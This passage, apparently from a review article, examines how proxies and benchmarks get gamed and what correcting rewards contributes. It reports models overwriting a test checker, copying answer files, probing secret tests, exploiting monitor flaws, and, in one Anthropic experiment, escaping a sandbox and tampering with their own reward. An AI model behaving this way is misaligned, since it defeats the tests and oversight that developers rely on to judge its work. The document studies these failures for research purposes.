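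Repairs also bring diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose about 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Frequent faults show up early, leaving rare ones. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault hardly matters to an ordinary user, who is very unlikely to encounter it.

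Proxies differ from the software that Littlewood and Strigini had in mind because an optimiser doesn't rely on chance to find errors. Their result requires tests that resemble later use, and they warn that nobody knows how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Optimisation changes the environment by steering towards outputs that the proxy scores too highly, so the failure rate depends on the optimiser and doesn't stay constant.

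Suppose a chatbot writes one draft per question, and 10,000 answers have contained no exploit. On the assumption of ignorance, there is about an even chance that the next 10,000 will contain none either. Its developers then switch to best-of-1,000 sampling, with a reward model that would score an exploit above any honest draft. Each answer is now chosen from 1,000 drafts, so ten new answers involve as many drafts as the whole old record. The chatbot now has about an even chance of giving ten answers without an exploit, and about a 0.1 per cent chance of giving 10,000. The old record can be converted in this way because the drafts come from the same source as before. Training the model on the reward changes which drafts it produces, so the same conversion no longer works.

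The calculation also assumes that someone notices every failure. Popular chatbots answer so many questions that t₀ can become very large within weeks. This would be strong evidence in favour of their rewards if people checked the answers, but an exploit that nobody recognises counts as another clean answer.

Littlewood and Strigini also consider relying on the correction loop's record instead of the proxy's. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion about it should expect the next application to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). A laboratory that has repaired ten gamed rewards out of ten can claim about a 92 per cent chance of repairing the eleventh. That leaves a one-in-twelve chance of failure, and the estimate holds only if the eleventh case resembles the other ten. Engineers have no accepted measure of similarity between programs,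 and a repair on a much more capable system may not belong in the same series.

A proxy's good record can't establish that it will be reliable far beyond the conditions in which people collected that record, although this doesn't show that proxies are unreliable. Strong confidence needs other support. For next-token prediction, that support comes from the argument that accurate probabilities minimise the loss, however strong the optimiser is. Where no such argument exists, developers can limit how much depends on the proxy. For example, under guidelines for British nuclear plants, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which encouraged designers to add separate safety mechanisms.

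### Lists of gamed proxies

People who worry about gaming also have a selection problem. Researchers publish lists of examples, and a case gets onto a list because a proxy failed. Every case on the list would therefore be a failure even if gaming were rare.

The length of a list of gamed proxies doesn't help much either in estimating how often proxies are gamed. Suppose a list has 60 entries and people report one gamed proxy in ten, so that about 600 have been gamed. That would be 60 per cent of all proxies if researchers had written 1,000, but 0.06 per cent if they had written a million. We can't work out the reporting rate or the total from the list. A list that grows each year may reflect more gaming, more machine learning or more people looking for amusing examples.

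Retelling the same examples also makes reward hacking seem more common. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce it with a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so that it can collect more, and with the CoastRunners boat. Writers on the subject often use the boat because it is such a clear example, but their retellings all describe a single case.

Dahl (2026) describes the general difficulty in a comment on a study that compared research ideas proposed by language models with those in published papers. The study found that the models proposed connecting two existing lines of work much more often than the papers did. Dahl objects that published ideas are survivors. People may have just as many ideas of this kind but drop them because they are easy to think of and seldom worth publishing. In principle, a statistician could correct for this by dividing the number of published ideas of each kind by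 the chance that such an idea reaches print, but nobody has observed those chances.

The same correction shows that the literature on proxies is weak evidence of how often they are gamed. Imagine 100 published rewards, of which 95 are sound and 5 gamed. If researchers publish half of their sound rewards and a twentieth of their gamed ones, they must have written 190 sound and 100 gamed, so the rate of gaming is 34 per cent. If they publish both kinds equally often, the rate is 5 per cent. A list of failures has the opposite bias, but we can't assume the two biases cancel when it is combined with the published successes, because we don't know how large they are.

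Lists of failures are still good evidence for some claims that don't depend on how often gaming happens. One real case refutes the claim that a certain type of proxy can't be gamed, and a varied collection shows designers which mechanisms to look for.

To make the comparison fair, Dahl proposes asking people for first ideas under the same conditions as the models, or sampling rejected and abandoned work. The same approach for proxies would require teams to log every reward before its first training run and later report which ones they kept, patched or abandoned. In the Hungry-Thirsty study, researchers came close to this by recording the rewards people tried as well as those they submitted, but the study covered 30 people and one small grid.

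## Experiments with and without correction of the reward

Researchers can measure what correction contributes by withholding it, even though they can't recover the rewards that teams dropped without logging. They train one system on a fixed proxy and another on a proxy that somebody keeps revising, then compare how well each system achieves the true goal, or something they treat as the true goal. If the system trained on the fixed proxy does just as well, correction added little.

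### Reward models without fresh feedback

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported an early comparison of this kind. Agents learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots without seeing the score. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained on its predictions. The contractors kept judging clips of the agent's latest behaviour, so the reward model continued to learn as the agent did. Between 15 minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the tasks.

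In one variant, all the comparisons came from the start of training. Agents that learned Pong this way sometimes avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, which led to extremely long volleys. The early clips came from an agent that could barely play, so they probably taught the reward model much more about missing the ball than about beating an opponent. Fresh feedback therefore removes exploits and also teaches the reward model about situations that a weaker agent never reached. The Pong result doesn't show how much each of these effects matters.

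A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined such comparisons with demonstrations of good play. Without using the game's own rewards, their agents beat an imitation baseline in seven of nine games and were superhuman in two. The researchers also froze finished reward models and trained new agents on them. In some games, the predicted reward rose while the real score stayed low. These reward models had already been used in a full training run, so they worked by the usual standard, but they did not train a second agent well once nobody was updating them.

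### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how long a fixed reward model stays reliable. They needed far more measurements than they could afford to buy from human raters, so they replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its score as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, which they never updated, and tracked the gold score.

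The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's own score kept climbing. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α reflects how much each step away from the start helps, and β reflects how quickly over-optimisation reduces the gain. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

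Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. For large n, the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, so the gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers. It is still 1.16 at 60,000 answers and would not fall to zero until about 200 billion. With these numbers, users of best-of-n would have little reason to correct the reward model.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. This was a real prediction, but only about how one simulated evaluator behaves.

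Reinforcement learning can move a model much farther from its starting point. In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) before performance on the true objective began to fall. Training against a fixed reward model can therefore improve a model a fair amount before the reward model needs replacing.

The rise and fall of the gold score also shows that reward-model error is not only independent, bell-shaped noise. If it were, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have some other shape or that another kind of Goodhart effect is involved.

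Larger reward models and more training data both raised the gold score. A larger language model did not over-optimise more. The 1.2-billion- and 6-billion-parameter versions peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This counts against the idea that a more capable system always exploits a fixed proxy more, as the larger networks did on Pan and colleagues' simulated motorway, but the comparison covered only two model sizes. A KL penalty improved the gold score no more than early stopping would have.

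Some training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Such methods tend to reward long answers, so the paper also tests a correction for length. The correction changed how well the models did at a given distance, but it didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

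### Retraining the reward model in rounds

None of these curves is shown beside one from a run in which the reward was corrected. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) includes such a run. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, but here a gold model with 7 billion parameters replaced the humans. In each of four rounds, a small language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices and optimised the language model against it for 6,000 steps. The optimised model wrote the answers for the next round, so any exploit it used often would appear in the answers the gold model compared.

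The first round amounts to training on a fixed reward model. Once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, the gold score collapsed and turned negative. When the researchers repeated the loop and restarted the language model from its original version each time, the gold score stayed positive at the same KL divergences. The gap between the reward model and the gold model narrowed from round to round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round. Every design still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth.

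More data could explain part of this improvement. The best method trained each reward model on the comparisons from every round, so by the fourth round it had 4,000 comparisons, up from 1,000 in the first. Gao and colleagues had already found that four times as much data helps a great deal, while making four passes through the same data does not help. But Wolf and colleagues also tried using only the newest 1,000 comparisons, which worked somewhat worse than using them all but still far better than the first round. Since the first round also used 1,000 comparisons, this improvement must have come from judging the answers that the optimised model gave.

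Correcting the reward did not always fix the model that had trained on it. In one version of the experiment, each round continued training the previous round's language model instead of restarting. The model over-optimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Blending its weights with those of an earlier version helped on average, but the worst runs did not recover. A developer who finds an exploit late may therefore need to discard training as well as fix the reward.

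The gold model makes these experiments practical, but it also removes a large part of the problem because its scores are correct by definition. If it scored confident answers higher even when they were false, the experiment would count those false answers as successes, and a reward model that learned the same bias would look more accurate. Retraining closes the gap between the reward model and the evaluator, but not the gap between the evaluator and the true goal. Human raters' judgments also differ from the true goal, so the improvement over four rounds is close to a best case for the correction loop. The experiment was also small, with a language model of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 or 160 million, and larger reward models did better.

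### A loophole in a coding task

*Steering RL Training* offers a cleaner comparison. It trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems, using a function named run_tests to check each solution. In one set of runs, the researchers left a loophole that let the model's own code replace this function, for example with one that checked nothing. They named the function in the prompt but didn't say that the model could overwrite it.

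Before training, the model gamed the task or tried to in 0.09 per cent of its answers. With the loophole open, the model discovered it in every run within about 80 to 100 training steps, and the finished models gamed 79 per cent of the test problems. They solved another 14 per cent but overwrote the checker anyway. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole gamed them about 0 per cent of the time.

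The researchers then left the loophole open and corrected the reward in other ways. When they used a perfectly accurate monitor to detect gaming and set the penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer, gaming stayed at about 0 per cent. When they instead discarded the gamed answers from training, the gaming rate was 0.9 per cent. Models trained by either method also solved more problems than models that had never had a loophole, which surprised the researchers.

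This is as direct a measurement of correction as the literature offers, because the model, the problems and the flaw were the same with and without it. But the monitor was perfect only because the researchers had planted the loophole and knew what to look for. To imitate a less accurate monitor, they flipped some of its verdicts at random. At 90 per cent accuracy, with the penalty, the average rate of gaming rose to 15 per cent because one of the three runs learned the exploit. At 70 per cent, the monitor also penalised enough legitimate solutions to make the model worse at programming.

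A monitor's accuracy did not alone determine how well it prevented gaming. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, was right only about 80 per cent of the time during training, yet penalties based on it kept gaming at 0 per cent. It may have detected early signs of gaming that the other monitors did not flag. Each method had three runs, so chance could also explain some of the difference. In some runs the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitor, so the correction became another proxy for the model to game.

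### Eighty environments that models could game

Anthropic withheld correction from a much larger model in 2026. Modern language models train in many reinforcement-learning environments, each of which combines tasks, tools and a way of scoring the result. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of its larger models, on 80 of its real environments that it knew could be gamed.

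Beyond the particular exploits, the model learned to pursue high scores in general, and it took harmful actions to get them. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it), attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. The version before this training and several public Claude models did nothing as severe in the same cybersecurity simulations. The new model seemed well behaved where there was no obvious grader, so an ordinary inspection could easily have missed this behavior.

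How much this shows about correction depends on how ordinary training had handled the 80 environments. Each was included because monitoring had caught a model gaming it in at least one real training run, or because reviewers had found that a model could game it. Some of the 80 had therefore already rewarded gaming in ordinary training. Anthropic normally fixed or filtered out such environments, but reviewers dismissed some valid warnings as false alarms, and other flaws went undetected. Correction was partial and sometimes late for the public models, so they don't show what happens when developers remove every gameable environment.

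Comparing the experimental model with its earlier version shows that the extra training changed its behaviour, but it would take a third model, trained on repaired versions of the same 80 environments, to rule out the effect of extra training itself. The public models differ from the experimental one in many other ways, including training aimed specifically at good behaviour. Anthropic only suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents. The experiment makes a good case that uncorrected environments can do serious damage, but it doesn't measure how much of a normal model's good behaviour comes from repairing them.

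### Repairs during ordinary training

Anthropic's account of its ordinary training gives some idea of how much correction the process involves. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic returned to a version from before the problem and changed the training environments.

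By spring, Anthropic's teams were writing environments faster than they could check them. In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

This is one of the few real figures to compare with the invented failure rates in the example of 1,000 proxies, but it is hard to interpret. It includes broken tasks and configuration errors, so fewer than 10 per cent of the environments may have been gameable. On the other hand, these environments had already passed earlier checks, so the failure rate among first drafts was probably higher.

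*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports a similar effort. Its developers audited their environments before training, then merged another 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during training. Several of the faulty environments were public. SWE-Gym, in which a model repairs software, left the real repair in the project's version history, where the model could look it up. Another environment included the names of hidden tests in its feedback. A team that looked only at the scores from these environments would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

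Baker and colleagues at OpenAI also corrected rewards during training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) cites this 2025 work as a case of developers repeatedly patching the environment and the reward as new hacks appeared. Neither the Avalon fixes nor these patches come with an uncorrected run for comparison, so they are strong evidence that people repair rewards throughout training but much weaker evidence of what would have happened without those repairs. Many of the Avalon fixes also had nothing to do with gaming. For example, 982 tasks in one set lacked programs they needed.

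### Hardening tasks for finished models

Developers can also repair the tasks they use to test a finished model. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as analysing logs, building data pipelines and speeding up code. In the ordinary version, as is common practice, the models could access the grading scripts and other revealing files. One task required searching a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which took about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 instead found a file with the answers and copied them in two steps.

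In the hardened version, Thaman protected the files used for grading, restricted access to other files, checked each step and randomised intermediate results. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate on the tasks barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. When o3 could no longer reach the answer file, it solved the log task properly. The models could evidently do most of the tasks without exploits, and these simple repairs did not make the tasks harder.

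The benchmark also has a harder version of each task, with more data, tighter limits and decoys, but the same exploitable flaws. Honest solutions took a median of 23 steps instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, and the average of their rates doubled from 4.6 to 9.2 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 to 1.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0 to 1.2. As Thaman acknowledges, increases that small could be chance for any one model, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in all 13. A shortcut may become worth taking when the honest solution is longer. The result shows that a clean record on easy tasks is a poor guide to behaviour on harder ones, even when the flaws are the same, but it does not show that hardening stops working under pressure.

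A more serious limitation is that Thaman tested finished models and did not retrain them. Finding an exploit in a test doesn't make a model more likely to use it again, but training would reinforce whatever exploits remained. In *Steering RL Training*, training raised use of the loophole from 0.09 per cent to 79 per cent. An environment with a remaining exploit rate of 0.8 per cent could therefore be good enough for a test but still dangerous to train on.

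Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tested finished models in eight settings, including sales and customer service. Telling a model not to exploit a particular feature of its task, or letting it give up, reduced gaming substantially but didn't eliminate it. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and in every pair the later model gamed 32 to 170 per cent more. Any corrections the developers made during that training did not prevent the increase.

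### How much of the success comes from correction

Under light optimisation, correction explains very little of why a reward model works. Up to the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve, an uncorrected reward model improves answers, and developers who stop there can fairly say that their proxy worked as first written. But the proxy's score keeps rising past the peak, so to find it they have to measure the true goal separately or rely on earlier experiments that did. Stopping at the right time therefore depends on an evaluator, as revising the proxy does, even though it leaves the proxy unchanged.

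Correction explains much more of the result once optimisation goes past that point, or once the model finds an exploit that earns more reward than solving the task properly. For Qwen3-4B, correction accounted for nearly all of the difference between a model that gamed 79 per cent of its problems and one that hardly ever did. In the retraining experiment, the gold score at high divergence was positive with correction and negative without it.

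These large effects come from cases that researchers chose because something could go wrong. *Steering RL Training* planted its loophole, and Anthropic picked environments it knew could be gamed. A developer who stopped correcting a typical collection of environments would probably see a smaller effect, since most of the environments may be sound. But the effect could still exceed the share of faulty environments, because habits learned in those environments spread to others. Mythos Preview, for example, wrote notes to the reviewer even in tasks that had never rewarded them.

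The results extend most naturally to other learned reward models and to other tasks in which a system can reach its own grader. In both cases, a system can produce behaviour that the designers never checked, some of which scores well for the wrong reasons. The results don't extend to next-token prediction or to the score in Breakout, which a system has little room to game. Handwritten rewards for robots and cars fall in between. The Pong and frozen-reward results suggest that agents can game a fixed objective in physical tasks too, but nobody in these studies compared a car trained on the first draft of its reward with one trained on the ninth.

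Nearly all the measured benefits of correction also depended on an evaluator that was correct by design, such as a gold model or a monitor given information about the loophole. The benefit could be smaller when people or other AI systems are the evaluators. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment as severe as that summer's incidents revealed.

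## Benchmarks that were repaired, replaced or left alone

Designers seldom keep early versions of a reward, but benchmark makers publish theirs. Other people report scores on each version, and critics publicly explain why they want it changed. Outsiders can therefore check whether people revise benchmarks because systems gamed them or for some other reason.

### Four reasons to change a benchmark

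Faulty benchmark items should be corrected whether or not anyone has gamed the benchmark. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research that found wrong labels on about 6 per cent of the images in one ImageNet test set. Correcting such labels can change the ranking of models with similar scores.

Answers also leak. A language model may have read the test questions and their solutions somewhere in its training text. Its score then overstates its ability, as it would after gaming, but nothing had to search for a high score to bring this about. The answers arrived with everything else the developer collected. (A developer who included them on purpose would be gaming the benchmark.)

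A third reason is that scores approach the maximum. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, models reached human level and researchers kept competing over hundredths of a percentage point, so a harder second version followed. The high scores may just mean that the models had become good at the task.

The last reason, gaming, is the only one that directly supports the claim that correction hides gaming. But the reasons can overlap. For example, a test that accepts incomplete work is a faulty item that a model could also exploit.

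### SWE-bench from 2023 to 2026

SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures how well a model repairs software. Each problem comes from an issue that programmers had resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, but not the tests used to grade its work. Its repair has to pass both the tests that failed on the old code and the tests that check that everything else still works.

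OpenAI found many SWE-bench problems unfair. Some tests checked for details that the problem description left out, and others could fail because of the Python version. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers assigned to each, and in August 2024 OpenAI released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. The faults that prompted this first revision mostly made models look worse than they were, the opposite effect of gaming.

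In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned the Verified set too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them (about 82). Some tests accepted only one way of writing the repair, and one required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked for work that the description did not request, such as three repairs when it covered only one.

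Those 82 problems make up about 16 per cent of the full set. If all of them were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84 per cent. The best published score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and the limit created by the faulty problems may explain part of that slowdown.

The audit also found leaked answers. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of these required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning identified roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Leaks and faulty tests make each other worse, because a test that accepts only the original solution favours a model that was trained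 on it.

OpenAI therefore retired the Verified set over faulty items and leaked answers, though a ceiling on scores may also have contributed. It didn't accuse any model of gaming the benchmark. But the auditors had picked problems that a model often failed, so they were unlikely to find exploits, which would be among the problems that models pass.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer and more realistic tasks, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best score on its 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgements, counting 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were counted as broken in that review. OpenAI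 estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken overall.

The problem was again mainly faulty items, but some of the faults could raise scores. The engineers named weak tests, which let an incomplete repair pass, as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agents' review. A model may have repaired the software properly even when the tests were weak, so these figures don't measure how often models exploited them.

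The totals show that models were passing broken tasks. By the engineers' count, 34.1 per cent of the tasks are broken, so a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 65.9 per cent. The best model scored 80.3, so at least 14.4 points must have come from broken tasks. Weak tests can account for at most 9.4 of those points, so the model passed at least 5 per cent of the tasks despite some other fault. It may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it, but we can't tell which from the score.

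SWE-bench is good evidence that a benchmark needs repeated repair, but much weaker evidence that the repairs conceal gaming. It also gives little reason to expect repairs to be reliable. Three experts had approved each problem in the Verified set, but it still needed a successor, and the recommended one lasted about five months.

### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher detected rate than any other public model METR had run in the same set-up. In one case it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another it extracted source code that spelled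 out the expected answer.

METR normally counts a detected attempt at cheating as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours.

An invented example shows how a scoring rule can matter this much. A model makes ten attempts at tasks of the same length. It succeeds honestly in three, fails in three and cheats in four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 per cent and its horizon must be shorter than these tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon must be longer. If the evaluators discard the four cheating attempts, the model succeeds in three out of six and the horizon is exactly this length. For a model that rarely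 cheats, the three rules give nearly the same answer.

All three rules can mislead. Marking cheating as failure can understate a model's ability. In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, o3 solved the log task properly once it could no longer reach the answers. Marking cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts is reliable only if the rest are typical, and in this case it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Undetected exploits count as successes under all three rules. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats.

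METR considers none of the three figures robust. It in effect stopped relying on its own measure and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

This case fits the argument from correction better than anything in the history of SWE-bench. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. A reader who saw only that number would think the result unremarkable, because the scoring rule had already removed the gaming. The correction is visible here because METR published all three numbers. This was also the highest cheating rate METR had detected in that set-up, so it doesn't show that earlier scores hid as much cheating.

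### Test sets that nobody repaired

The best evidence against the argument comes from image classification. For almost ten years, researchers tested their models on the same images from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. If some of the designs they kept had scored well only because they happened to suit those images, the scores should have become a less accurate measure of how well models classify images in general.

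Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building new test sets. They collected fresh pictures from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and ran old and new models on the result. Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order of the models hardly changed, and improvements on the old images went with even larger improvements on the new ones. For CIFAR-10, the relation was roughly

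new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

so a model that scored 90 on the old images would score about 79 on the new ones, and a model that scored 95 would score about 88. A gain of 5 points had become a gain of more than 8. On ImageNet the multiplier was 1.11.

Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder new images, rather than to chance or to models having adapted to the old ones. With 10,000 new ImageNet pictures, chance accounts for about a point. If adaptation were responsible, later models should have lost more, because their designers had learned from more results on the old images, but later models lost less. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures, they could recover almost the original ImageNet scores.

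Two famous benchmarks could be exceptions. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) studied 120 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. During a contest, Kaggle shows contestants their scores on a public part of the test data. It picks the winner using a private part, on which it shows no scores until the end. The gap between the two scores therefore estimates how far contestants fitted their entries to the public part.

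In 33 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, public and private scores rose together and stayed close. Among the top tenth of entries, the gaps between the two scores were somewhat clearer but typically under one percentage point. The few contests with large gaps had obvious defects, such as a public test set of 90 examples or data from only seven people.

The rankings held without anyone having to revise these test sets, so correction can't explain why they held. Survivorship is also a weak objection, at least for Kaggle, because the researchers chose contests by their number of entries and type of score, not by how well they had turned out. The contestants did have a reason to avoid overfitting the public data, since it could lose them the prize.

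Neither study could detect an exploitable flaw that recurs whenever the test is rebuilt the same way. SNLI, a popular test of whether one sentence follows from another, had such a flaw. Dehghani and colleagues note that a model could often infer the right label from only one of the two sentences, because of habits in how people had written them. New examples from the same kind of writers would probably contain the same clues, so a model that relied on them would keep its rank. The 2019 studies are therefore strong evidence that researchers did not overfit to particular examples, but much weaker evidence about whether the tests measured what people cared about.

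### Why reuse did so little harm

Reusing test sets could in theory have done much more damage, because each score that researchers act on makes the next one a less independent check. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt suggested in 2015 that researchers mainly respond when a model clearly beats the record, so most scores don't affect their later choices. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) adds that competing models tend to make similar predictions, which also limits overfitting. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), Feldman, Frostig and Hardt prove that a reused test is harder to overfit when each question has many possible answers, as in ImageNet.

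Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied AI agents that do machine-learning research. One agent searched for good models on eight datasets and saw their scores on validation data, which it could not train on. Another agent condensed the winning strategy into a note of at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from the note and the training data. The fresh agent came within 5 per cent of 38 of the first agent's 41 record scores, or beat them. A note that short has little room for the quirks of individual examples, so the gains must have come mostly from choices that are good in general.

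In another experiment, agents learned only whether each new model had beaten the record. With 50 models, roughly 14 million different sequences of yes and no can lead to a seventh record, so the search can end in at most that many different models. With 5,000 validation examples, it is very unlikely that any of those models has a validation score more than 4.7 points away from its true accuracy. With this limited feedback, the agents found models at least as good as those they found with full scores.

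The same agents overfitted badly when Bertran and colleagues showed them the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the result on fresh data. Often the agents had trained on the validation examples. The reused test is therefore a robust proxy in an ordinary search, but not when the searcher sets out to exploit it. Ordinary searches can sometimes overfit too. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automatic searches for a model's best settings and found some overfitting of this kind in about 40 per cent of them.

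Current benchmarks also report more than one number, which weakens Blum and Hardt's explanation. Imagine three models tested on two tasks, with error rates of 10 and 90 per cent, 40 and 40, and 90 and 10. Each is the best under some weighting of the tasks, so each can count as a new record and influence what developers try next. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that for a fixed number of criteria the necessary test size grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. Once the number of criteria is about as large as log k, the test size has to grow with √k in the worst case. Going from a thousand submissions to a million would then require a test about 32 times as large, whereas under logarithmic growth the test would only need to double in size.

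Allouah and Duchi supported this with attacks on four language-model benchmarks. Their program submitted thousands of random mixtures of two existing models, then used the feedback to build a final mixture. When the feedback gave separate scores for each task, the final mixture ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95 per cent of trials on average. When the feedback was a single overall score, this happened in 48.5 per cent of trials. Developers do not normally work this way, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

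Hardt has since written a book about why benchmarks worked, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). In an essay of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts the usual complaints about benchmarks, including gaming, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He defends them by arguing that model rankings carry over to new data even though accuracy figures don't. When researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on ImageNot, a deliberately different collection of noisy web images, the designs ranked in the same order.

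Hardt doesn't expect language model rankings to be as reliable. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of web text, so a worse model can outrank a better one because its training data included more material like the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports direct evidence of this across 20 benchmarks. Some base models, which have had no training as assistants, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked items lowered some scores substantially and changed the ranking. The reassuring results from 2019 came from tests whose examples had stayed out of the training data, so they don't extend to these benchmarks. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific material before comparing them, which evens out their preparation without changing the test.

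### How the choice of tasks picks a winner

A ranking of models can stay the same on new examples of the same tasks and still depend on which tasks people chose. Dehghani and colleagues re-ranked about 55 models using subsets of the eight language tasks in SuperGLUE. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top threes. On a set of 19 image tasks, the ranking from a single task agreed only moderately with the overall ranking, with an average Kendall's τ of about 0.60.

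Researchers develop the methods that do well on the accepted tasks and neglect the others, so the surviving methods look better than they would under a different but equally sensible selection of tasks. No model exploits the benchmark here, and nobody has to tune a method to the test questions. Reviewers strengthen the effect when they ask for results on the familiar benchmarks. In fields without a standard set of benchmarks, such as recommender systems, researchers can also choose tasks that suit their own method.

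Dehghani and colleagues found that all the highly cited papers on improving pretrained language models (those with more than 500 citations) used the older GLUE benchmark, also a collection of language tasks. Seven of GLUE's eight tasks involve comparing two or more pieces of text. This suits transformers, the design behind today's language models, because they can process the texts together. Dehghani and colleagues argue that other tasks of equal practical value might have encouraged researchers to develop different designs.

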